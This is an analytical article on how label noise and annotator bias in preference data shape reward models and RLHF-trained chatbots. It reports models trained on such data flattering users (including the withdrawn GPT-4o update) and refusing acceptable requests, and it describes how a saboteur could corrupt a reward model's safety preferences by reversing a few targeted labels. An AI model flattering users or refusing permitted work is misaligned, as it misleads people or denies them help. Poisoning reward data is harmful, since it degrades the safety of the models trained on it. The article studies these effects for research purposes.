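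Even if the finding holds, annotators don't normally reverse the label on every close pair. In the three-day repeat test, people repeated more than half of their slight preferences. Unstable answers push the labels on close pairs towards an even split, which is nearly right for those pairs. Most close pairs would be labelled the wrong way only if annotators shared a bias.

There is also a theoretical reason to care about close pairs. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on how much quality is lost by picking the answer with the highest estimated score. If people may be split almost 50:50 on many pairs, cutting the squared error in the scores by a factor of 1,000 lowers the limit by only a factor of 10. If the best answer is always clearly ahead, the same cut lowers the limit by up to a factor of 1,000, because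 an imprecise reward model can still pick an answer that leads by a wide margin. These limits are worst-case guarantees, not estimates of a typical model's loss.

A large experiment shows that label errors can do little harm when they are concentrated on close pairs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to judge 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 requests. In one set of labels, the answer with the higher gold-model score always won. In the other, the researchers drew each winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used them to pick the best of many candidate answers, and scored those picks with the gold model.

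With noiseless labels, the gain in gold score grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm only from 2.5 to 3.6. The same curve fitted the noisy results slightly less closely. For the smallest model, it explained 95% of the variation in the gains, compared with 99% for noiseless labels. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

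The noise followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a pair with a gap of 0.2 had a 45% chance of the "wrong" label, but a pair with a gap of 4 had only a 2% chance. A reward model that assumes Bradley–Terry already accounts for these errors and can't learn how large each gap is without them, so the result doesn't show that it can ignore any third of its labels being bad. The good fit also concerns only the shape of the curve, not its height, so a model trained on noisy labels could do much worse than one trained on clean labels and still follow the same law.

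The experiment helps to interpret the disputed labels in real datasets. About 66% of these 300,000 labels match the gold model's preferences, barely more than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Yet every label came from an ideal Bradley–Terry annotator with fixed scores.

### Why test accuracy can hide the damage

Wu's condition with 0% added flips used the ordinary HH-RLHF labels, a good share of which other judges dispute, so the added flips came on top of existing errors. Wu estimates the existing noise at 10–15%, although the agreement rate between researchers and crowdworkers could mean it is about 25%. Shen and colleagues also suspected existing noise, because predictions for HH-RLHF fell towards 50% with fewer added flips than for most of the other datasets. But they found that the pairs of answers in HH-RLHF are unusually similar, which would keep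 predictions close to 50% even with perfect labels.

The errors in the test labels matter as well. If a model ranks a share *a* of test pairs correctly and a random share *t* of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is

$$a' = (1-2t)\,a + t$$

The flip formula applies here too. If 25% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect reward model would score 75%, and any measured loss of accuracy would be half the real loss. DeBERTa's measured drop of 4.5 points at 30% flips would then be a real drop of 9 points, and its 0.9-point drop at 10% flips would be a real drop of 1.8 points. Under Wu's own estimate of the noise, the real drop at 30% flips would be about 6 points. Correcting for noisy test labels therefore makes the losses in this experiment larger, but not disastrous.

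A separate benchmark avoids this problem if its labels are cleaner. That may be one reason Afsharrad and colleagues found a larger drop of 8.6 points at the equivalent of 25% flips. They also had only 8,677 training pairs, about a twentieth as many as Wu, so the errors had much less data to average out over.

Systematic errors can even look like good performance when the test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels. In the earlier case, where the shorter answer is better by 0.5 but 30% of annotators always pick the longer one, 56% of the test labels favour the longer answer. A reward model that has learned to favour the longer answer would score 56% on such pairs, while one that ranked the answers by quality would score 44%.

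## How much do bad labels change the trained model?

A small error in the reward model's scores can cause a large change in behaviour, because the policy's probabilities depend exponentially on those scores. In the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. When β is low, training pulls the policy only weakly towards the original model, and even small differences in score change the probabilities a lot.

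### How training multiplies an error

Suppose an error adds 0.2 to the score of every flattering answer, and β is 0.1. The error multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. If 10% of answers would have been flattering without the error, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which is a share of 45%. A slight bias in the labels could cause this error, because the Bradley–Terry model fits a bonus of 0.2 when 55% of annotators choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers.

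| Annotators who choose the flattering answer | Bonus in the score | Flattering answers, β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 12% | 27% | 55% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 20% | 86% | 99.7% |

The 53% row corresponds to the earlier example, in which stressed annotators produced a fifth of the labels. These figures describe the end point of training, and developers usually stop before reaching it. Raising β reduces the damage, but it also reduces what the policy learns from the accurate part of the scores.

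By contrast, if random flips halve every score, the exponent becomes *r*/(2β), as if the developer had doubled β, and halving β undoes the change. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward that ranks answers correctly is enough for the policy to improve. However, a policy trained on noisy labels may still improve much less than one trained on clean labels.

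In practice, retuning β can't repair everything, because random flips shrink large gaps in reward more than small ones and no single β restores them all. Flips may also leave some errors at full size, such as the preference for long answers that remained in Wu's reward model when its labels were random. Suppose flips halve the reward differences that reflect quality but leave a bonus of 0.1 for length. At a β of 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of a long answer by 2.7. If the developer halves β to restore the quality differences, the bonus multiplies the odds by 7.4.

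### Choosing the best of 64 answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by having the policy write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called Best-of-N. Wu used it to test the reward models trained on flipped labels. A Gemma model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 requests from HH-RLHF, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest among the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. The reward model trained without added flips then scored the selected answers.

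Picks made by that same clean model scored 0.335 higher than a random choice. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew and was practically zero at 50%. But every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as N increased, which Wu calls an illusion of optimization.

The rising scores are less surprising than they seem, because the highest of 64 scores is almost always higher than the highest of two. If scores were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the highest of 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average. It was also predictable that 50% flips would produce no gain, since those labels contain no information about which answer is better. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a policy by the scores of the reward model that selected its answers.

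The test used the clean model to score all the choices, including its own, so its gain was bound to be positive. The clean model had also learned any systematic errors in the original HH-RLHF labels, so the test counted answers that fitted those errors as good. The experiment therefore measures only how far added flips move the selection away from answers the clean model scores highly, which may differ from the answers people want.

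### When training continues for too long

In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one on the original labels and one with 30% of those labels randomly flipped. They then trained a policy against each using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for this step. The policy trained against the first reward model won 74.3% of comparisons, and the policy trained against the second won 48.7%. A separate reward model, which stood in for human experts, gave the second policy's answers lower scores late in training.

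That policy also moved further from the original model than the first one did, whereas doubling β would have kept it closer. So the flips must have done more than shrink the scores evenly. The noisy reward model had probably given some poor answers high scores, and the policy learned to produce them. Lowering β produces better answers when the reward model is accurate, but when it is inaccurate, lowering β can also push the policy towards answers that were wrongly scored highly.

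Researchers call this over-optimization, and it can happen without added label flips. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people preferred the policy's answers after 79 steps of ordinary PPO to the original model's, but quality had dropped sharply by step 158, even though the reward model's scores rose throughout. In a separate experiment, adding 15% label noise to the reward model's training data lowered final quality for every algorithm tested.

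*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system that simulates annotators with language models, offers some evidence that inconsistent labels contribute to over-optimization. Over-optimization appeared with human labels and with simulated annotators whose judgments varied, but not when GPT-4 labeled everything using a single prompt. It was strongest when the simulation combined 13 different annotators with random label noise, and it also seemed to occur with noise alone. The researchers suggest that variation between annotators, and within the same annotator, makes the reward model worse. However, a single GPT-4 judge's preferences are also simpler and more uniform than those of a group of people, which may make them easier to imitate.

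### Training on deliberately flipped labels

In DPO, a wrong label acts directly on the policy (*PLC-DPO*, 2026). Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage at error rates from 5% to 50%. They had a language model with 770 million parameters write summaries of Reddit posts and helpful replies in conversations. To label pairs of these answers, they used a larger reward model trained on human preferences, whose judgments they treated as correct. They then corrupted some of the labels and trained the small model on them with DPO. They measured success by how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

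When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the model it started from when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did worse only when the labels were completely random.

The sharp drop at the end is consistent with the math of random flips. Going from 10% to 20% flips raises the number of labels needed for the same certainty by a factor of about 1.8, while going from 40% to 45% raises it by a factor of four. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites the 30-point loss without mentioning that it applies only at very high noise. If around a quarter of real labels are wrong, which is at the high end of what the disagreements between judges suggest, a typical dataset would be on the part of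 the curve where the drop is more gradual.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label noise and found that each did similar harm at the same error rate. One kind flipped labels regardless of the answers, and the other two made mistakes more likely on close pairs. None favoured answers with a particular feature, so the result may not hold for errors that do. Raising β didn't help, and in some cases it made the results worse. This would make sense if random flips already act partly like a higher β.

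More recent experiments have found losses of a similar size. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They compared each result with a model trained by DPO on the unaltered labels, so a win rate of 50% means no loss. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped, the win rates were 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%. Giving the training method the exact flip rate recovered only part of the loss, although newer correction methods did better.

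In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, rose from 17.1% before preference training to 32.1% after it. With 20% of the labels flipped, the score rose to 25.1%, so the flips removed nearly half of the gain. Repeated training runs on unaltered labels varied by only about 1.4 points, so the 7-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

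| Experiment | Errors added | Result is the win rate against | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, DPO | Random | DPO on unaltered labels | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Cho and colleagues, SimPO | Random | AlpacaEval 2 baseline | 32.1% | – | 25.1% | – |
| Xu and colleagues, DPO on UltraFeedback | Linked to features | Starting model | 67.0% | 60.1% | 56.4% | 64.7% |
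| Xu and colleagues, DPO on HH_Golden | Linked to features | Starting model | 87.0% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

The opponents differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Automatic judges decided all of these comparisons. "No added errors" means the labels as published, including any mistakes they already had.

### When the errors follow the content

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which the label errors depended on the answers. Xu and colleagues argue that annotators are more likely to mislabel some pairs than others, for example when the answers are long. They built a small model that calculated a flip probability from features of each pair, such as length, and reversed the label whenever that probability was above 80%. Every pair whose features put it above that threshold therefore had the wrong label, even if only 10% of all labels were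 wrong.

The results vary a great deal. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected answers are very different, flipping 10% of the labels cut a small model's win rate against its starting point from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, the same model did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%, so something other than the flip rate must also affect these win rates by several points. The drop on HH_Golden is too large for that kind of variation to explain, but it may be specific to that dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the extended version of the paper, attributes the fragility to overfitting when the two answers come from clearly different sources.

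In both cases, test accuracy was a poor guide to answer quality, so ranking two existing answers is evidently a different skill from writing a good new one. With 10% of the labels flipped on HH_Golden, the trained model still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, although its answers had become much worse. With 40% flipped on UltraFeedback, it ranked only 52% correctly, yet its answers beat the starting model's 64% of the time.

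Cho and colleagues compared random and systematic label errors by training Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data, with labels flipped either at random or in a way that made shorter answers look better. They then measured how accurately the trained models ranked test pairs. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped to favour shorter answers, Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels, ranked answers less accurately than ordinary DPO. A method designed for noisy labels may therefore give no protection when the errors favour a feature such as brevity. This test measured only rankings, so it doesn't show how the length-dependent flips affected the answers that the models wrote.

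### When does training increase flattery?

Flattery is the systematic error for which researchers have worked out the most complete theory. Shapira and colleagues consider a user who holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If the original model agrees with probability *p*, training changes that probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\left(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

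where each *m* is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers of that kind. Agreement increases exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger. In the earlier example, the averages are 7.4 and 1, and the formula gives the same rise from 10% to 45%. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) means that training changes little when the original model almost never agrees, or almost always does.

When β is high and training changes the model only slightly, the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This depends on the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer in each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreeing answers have the higher average reward whenever the log-odds of these shares, averaged over all such pairs, are positive.

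Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds in its favor are negative. Suppose a model can give ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correction. Annotators prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but they reject the tenth, which is dangerous, 99% of the time. The average log-odds are −0.09, so very gentle training (high β) would reduce agreement. At a β of 0.1, however, training makes the nine higher-scoring agreeing answers much more likely, and the tenth has little effect on the overall rate of agreement. If that rate started at 10%, it would rise to 85%. In this example, the average reliably predicts the direction of change only when β is above about 10, far higher than the 0.01 that Luo and colleagues used or the 0.5 that Gao and colleagues used. A developer who checks only the average score of flattering answers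 could therefore miss the increase in agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers led to more agreement with the user as N grew, while on the others it led to less. A policy trained with PPO also agreed with false beliefs more often than the model it started from.

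The average score predicted the direction of change well here, despite its theoretical weakness. But the researchers had instructed a model to write agreeing and correcting answers, which may differ from those it would write without such instructions. They also measured the bias in finished reward models and did not trace it to particular labels.

All of this can happen even when the labels are valid in the sense of Ghafouri and colleagues. Annotators may sincerely prefer answers that agree with the user, or they may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, as in PRISM, because the same person then supplies both the misconception and the label.

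### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

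The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings probably increased the shift toward flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

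For example, suppose the main signal scores flattering answers 0.1 lower than others, and user ratings score them 0.3 higher. If user ratings have a quarter of the total weight, the two effects cancel. If they have half the weight, flattering answers score 0.1 higher overall, and with a β of 0.1 their odds rise by a factor of 2.7. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

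The user test was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. A thumbs-up may have accurately recorded what someone liked at that moment, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence of what would be good for that person over a longer period. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is the best-known case in which human ratings may have made a deployed model worse, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect was. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the user ratings while keeping the other changes. The ratings also came from users during conversations, so the case doesn't show how paid annotators' mistakes affect a model.

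### If the models work, are the labels good enough?

Chatbots trained with RLHF are useful and popular, which shows that their labels contain some information, since training on completely random labels made Gao and colleagues' models slightly worse. But those models still improved when 45% of labels were wrong, which is the error rate a developer would get if 90% of annotators tossed a coin and the other 10% always chose the better answer. A model can therefore improve on its starting point even when most of its labels are non-attitudes.

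A model can improve after training even when bad labels have held it back. In the Mistral experiment, the model trained with 20% of the labels flipped gained 8 points on the benchmark, but could have gained 15 with better labels. A developer who had only the flipped data would have seen a clear improvement and had no reason to suspect the labels.

The success would also have to come from the preference data. A chatbot may have learned to write good code from its original training text, or from programs that checked its answers. In that case, we can't use its performance on code to judge the annotators. And the people or models that judge the chatbot must not share the annotators' biases. If both prefer long or flattering answers, a systematic error will look like an improvement, as it did in the GPT-4o user test.

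Even a fair, independent test mostly measures performance on common requests. If bad labels affected only 1% of requests, and the policy went from winning every comparison on those requests to losing every one, its overall win rate would fall by one percentage point. That is less than the variation between training runs in several of these experiments.

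## What happens when the bad labels concern safety?

Errors in safety labels are easy to miss in an overall win rate, because few ordinary requests call for a refusal. They can also change behaviour more abruptly than other errors, such as those about style, which make answers only gradually worse, because a slight error about refusing can decide whether the user gets an answer at all.

### From a label to a refusal

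Developers can use harm ratings of requests to build filters and to decide what the model should refuse. When labelers compare answers, they can prefer a refusal or reject it, as with any other answer.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI collected such comparisons. Annotators generated four answers to each request and scored them from 1 to 7. If OpenAI's policy called for a refusal, a short, polite refusal scored 7, a wordy one scored less, and an answer with forbidden content scored 1. If the policy allowed the request, a helpful answer was supposed to score highest and a refusal lowest. The researchers then turned the scores into pairs for the reward model.

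An annotator who misjudges the request therefore mislabels several pairs at once. If two of the four answers refuse and two comply, four of the six pairs derived from the scores compare a refusal with a compliant answer, and a single misjudgment reverses all four.

Labeling errors matter most for requests where refusing and answering earn nearly the same reward. As with flattering answers, the odds of a refusal grow exponentially with its lead in reward. Suppose the original model refuses half the time, β is 0.1, and refusing and answering are equally good. If just 52.5% of annotators choose the refusal, every refusal scores about 0.1 too high, and the trained model refuses about 73% of the time.

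| True reward for refusing minus answering | Refusals without the error | Refusals with the error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| −0.1 | 27% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The error barely affects clear cases, but it adds 23 percentage points to the refusal rate when the two options are equally good. A similar pattern appears in harm ratings if a developer refuses every request with an average rating above 50. An extra six points would raise a request's rating from 46 to 52 and cause a refusal, but a request rated 20 would still be accepted.

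### Unclear instructions and over-cautious models

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's early instructions had annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A label that favoured a helpful but harmful answer was therefore correct in training and wrong in evaluation. The researchers considered training the model to refuse some requests, but warned that it might start refusing innocent ones.

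In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said that vague instructions to annotators could lead a model to give advice on committing crimes after RLHF, but also to refuse harmless requests or hedge too much. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 refused because smoking is harmful. A later version advised against smoking and then suggested discount shops and duty-free stores. OpenAI had meanwhile added rewards for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. The report describes no experiment in which only the instructions changed, so it doesn't show how much of the problem vague instructions caused.

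Mu and colleagues report that when annotators ranked answers to requests about self-harm, some favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. These annotators may have sincerely thought the number was helpful, and their instructions did not mention considering where the user lived. Mu and colleagues also say that vague instructions can make a model judgmental, because annotators fall back on their own biases.

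Their main experiment shows that clear instructions aren't enough. The annotators had detailed guidelines and had been labelling similar requests for months. Their safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, but the share of acceptable requests that the trained model refused rose from 1.9% to 15.3%. The labels also reduced unsafe content as intended, from 31% to 0.2% of answers to unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

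Most of the wrongful refusals seem to have come from borderline requests. The researchers checked 283 requests by hand that they considered acceptable, so the 15.3% refusal rate is about 43 refusals. Up to 198 of the requests came from XSTest, a public set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In a separate automatic check, the model refused only 4.5% of the XSTest questions, which would be about nine. That would leave about 34 refusals among the other 85 requests, a rate of about 40%. Real users had sent those requests, and OpenAI's moderation software had flagged them.

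An earlier run had gone much further, producing a model that refused every acceptable request in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced this to the mix of comparisons, because too few of those for acceptable requests included a low-scoring refusal. A reward model can learn that refusals are good if they win on dangerous requests in its training data and rarely lose on safe ones. Every label could have been correct, so an over-cautious model doesn't prove that annotators made mistakes.

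A model can be less cautious without becoming much less safe. When the team replaced the human safety labels with a language model that graded answers against short written rules, wrongful refusals fell to 3%, while unsafe answers on WildChat rose only to 4%. The team also found that a reward model trained on outdated safety data refused too much. Those labels may have been valid when annotators gave them, but OpenAI's policy had since changed.

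### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unreliable annotators push safety labels in one direction. They used the harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues gave the raters a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about trafficking children as an example of 100, and told them to use their own values in between.

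Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and that an annotator's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating. They conclude that treating all annotators equally gives unstable, permissive judgments as much weight as stable ones. They also report that dropping the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

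These results depend on how the researchers measured inconsistency. Without repeated requests, they could not measure test–retest agreement. Instead, they grouped requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random groups of her ratings}}$$

A value near 1 means an annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

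An annotator who rates nearly everything as very harmful can look consistent simply because her ratings barely vary. The formula partly corrects for this by dividing the variation within themes by the variation within random groups, which will also be small. But the correction fails if she gives low ratings to a few plainly harmless requests that belong to no theme. In the following example, two annotators rate 150 requests, and each theme contains equal numbers of borderline and severe requests.

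| | Number of requests | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in no theme | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Borderline, in a theme | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| Severe, in a theme | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Average rating | | 74 | 42 |
| Inconsistency | | 0 | About 1 |

Both annotators could have firm opinions and give every request the same rating a month later. The lenient one gets the worse result because she distinguishes borderline from severe requests within a theme. Developers need that distinction for requests near the boundary between refusing and answering. The example is extreme, but its conditions are plausible. About 18% of the PluriHarms requests were written to have little or no harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues assigned a theme only when three language models agreed it was directly relevant.

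The "consistent" and "inconsistent" halves of the annotators also differed less than their names suggest. In the study's statistical model, inconsistency varied more between themes than between people. The variance between people was 0.008, which implies that the two halves' averages differed by only about 0.14. Most annotators had an average inconsistency below 1, so their ratings were more orderly than random groups would be.

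Leniency may also reflect sincere values. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings by themselves, and 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Still, they are evidence that carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, so a developer who dropped the lenient half could be removing a point of view.

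### How many verdicts would change?

The 18.6% figure seems to be a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and classed a request as harmful when most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels from the inconsistent half on 11. Dropping the inconsistent half therefore changed 11.3% of the verdicts. A figure close to 18.6% results only from adding the two counts, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%.

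Small panels could explain some of these changes. If 55 of 100 annotators rate a request above 50, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict about 41% of the time. Repeated sampling reduces this problem, but the researchers report no comparison with panels drawn from a random half of the annotators.

The rest is what one would expect from selecting stricter people. The consistent half's ratings average 13.2 points higher than the other half's, so keeping only the consistent half raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. Choosing the stricter half by any other criterion would also push borderline requests over the threshold. PluriHarms contains many borderline requests because Li and colleagues designed 64% of its requests to fall in the middle of the harm scale. In ordinary use, where most requests are clearly harmless, far fewer verdicts would change.

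Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they say whether filtering would help is still an open question. If the stricter annotators are right, their ratings would make a model safer, but if they are too strict, filtering would make it refuse more acceptable requests, and OpenAI's model already refused too many.

A better test would repeat the ratings and compare annotators whose first ratings were similar, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go higher. If lenient annotators still changed their ratings more, the case for giving their labels less weight would be much stronger.

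### A few labels can carry the safety signal

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on altered safety labels. They started with about 102,000 comparisons from the safety datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, and two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. They found 32 safety-related features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. They then used these features to rank the comparisons by how strongly each one taught the reward model to prefer safe answers.

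The researchers reversed the labels at the top of this ranking, trained new reward models, and compared them with models for which they had reversed the same number of labels at random. These are the results for the 1B model, as percentages of test pairs ranked correctly:

| Labels reversed | Safety, random | Safety, targeted | Chat, random | Chat, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
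| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

Reversing about 510 targeted labels (0.5%) lowered the model's safety score by nine points, while reversing ten times as many at random did not lower it. With 5% of labels reversed, the 3B model's safety score fell from 94.9 to 75.1 when the reversals were targeted, but only to 93.9 when they were random. Random errors also did little to lower safety scores in the earlier experiment on HelpSteer2.

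A small share of wrong labels can make a reward model learn a safety preference backwards if they all concern the same kind of comparison. Suppose 8% of the data compare a clear refusal with a dangerous answer, and all the reversed labels, 5% of the total, fall within that group. Then 62.5% of the labels in that group are wrong, and a reward model learns a preference backwards when more than 50% are wrong. A developer who checked a random sample of the whole dataset would find an error rate of only about 5%.

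The chat scores would not have revealed the problem either, since they stayed at about 90 when the targeted reversals did the most damage to safety. Even the safety score can hide the kind of damage, because the benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), combines pairs where a refusal should win with pairs where an answer should win.

These results show how harmful a few errors can be, not how harmful they usually are. Shi and colleagues chose the labels that contributed most to safety, and ordinary annotators are least likely to get such clear comparisons wrong. A saboteur could do more harm to a reward model with a few chosen labels than with many random ones. Annotators who shared a dislike of refusals could have a similar effect without meaning to.

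In another comparison from the same experiment, Shi and colleagues chose pairs by the difference between the reward model's scores, apparently reversing the clear pairs, which had the largest gaps. With 5% of labels reversed, the 1B model's safety score fell to 77.7 and its chat score to 57.5. This fits the Bradley–Terry arithmetic and contradicts Wu's finding that reversing clear pairs did little damage.

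Dropping labels made much less difference. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of comparisons that supported safety least, the safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2 for the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the 3B model. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. The reported scores are consistent with a test of 740 pairs, so the 1B model's gain would be about 14 pairs. Targeted removal beat random removal at every level they tried, from 2% to 10%, but by no more than about two points. The models had little room to improve. The researchers also did not train a policy to see whether its behaviour changed.

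### When users vote against refusals

Users of LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, seem to share a dislike of refusals. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find recurring differences between the two answers in each vote. A language model described each difference in words, and the researchers estimated how it affected an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

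Refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered it by 14 points. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A developer who combines the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting labels about when to refuse. If those labels roughly cancel out, refusing and answering will earn similar rewards, and small errors elsewhere in the data could determine whether the model refuses.

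The 31 points reflect more than a taste for harmful content. Movva and colleagues found the refusal feature in 16% of pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the feature must also cover milder forms of not helping. Some refusals will have been unjustified, and votes against those are useful feedback. However, when the researchers read the pairs where the feature was strongest, most paired a correct refusal of a toxic request with an answer that often contained unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

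Movva and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark. It ranked the safe answer first in only 8.9% of the safety cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes where the refusal feature was strongest, the safety score rose to 46.2%. Scores on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

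A thousand votes is a small part of this dataset, which drew on two releases totaling about 240,000 votes. As in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, a few labels on one kind of comparison had a large effect on safety and almost none on anything else. But the improved reward model still scored only 46.2%, failing to put the safe answer first in more than half of the cases. The study also doesn't show how a chatbot trained against this model would behave. It might refuse too much, because some of the 1,000 refusals could have been unjustified.

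The same votes determine LMArena's public ranking of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with votes against refusals reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A company that tunes a model to place higher in the original ranking therefore has a reason to make the model refuse less, even if the company never trains on the votes.

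### Is a vote for a harmful answer invalid?

Movva and colleagues call these votes misaligned, a term that doesn't distinguish mistaken votes from merely unwelcome ones. Many probably express genuine preferences. Someone who asks for a sexual story and votes for the chatbot that wrote it has answered LMArena's question, and would probably vote the same way next week. Other users may only be testing whether they can get a chatbot to break its rules, so their votes would record which chatbot did. Nobody has asked LMArena users to repeat their votes, so the size of the two groups is unknown.

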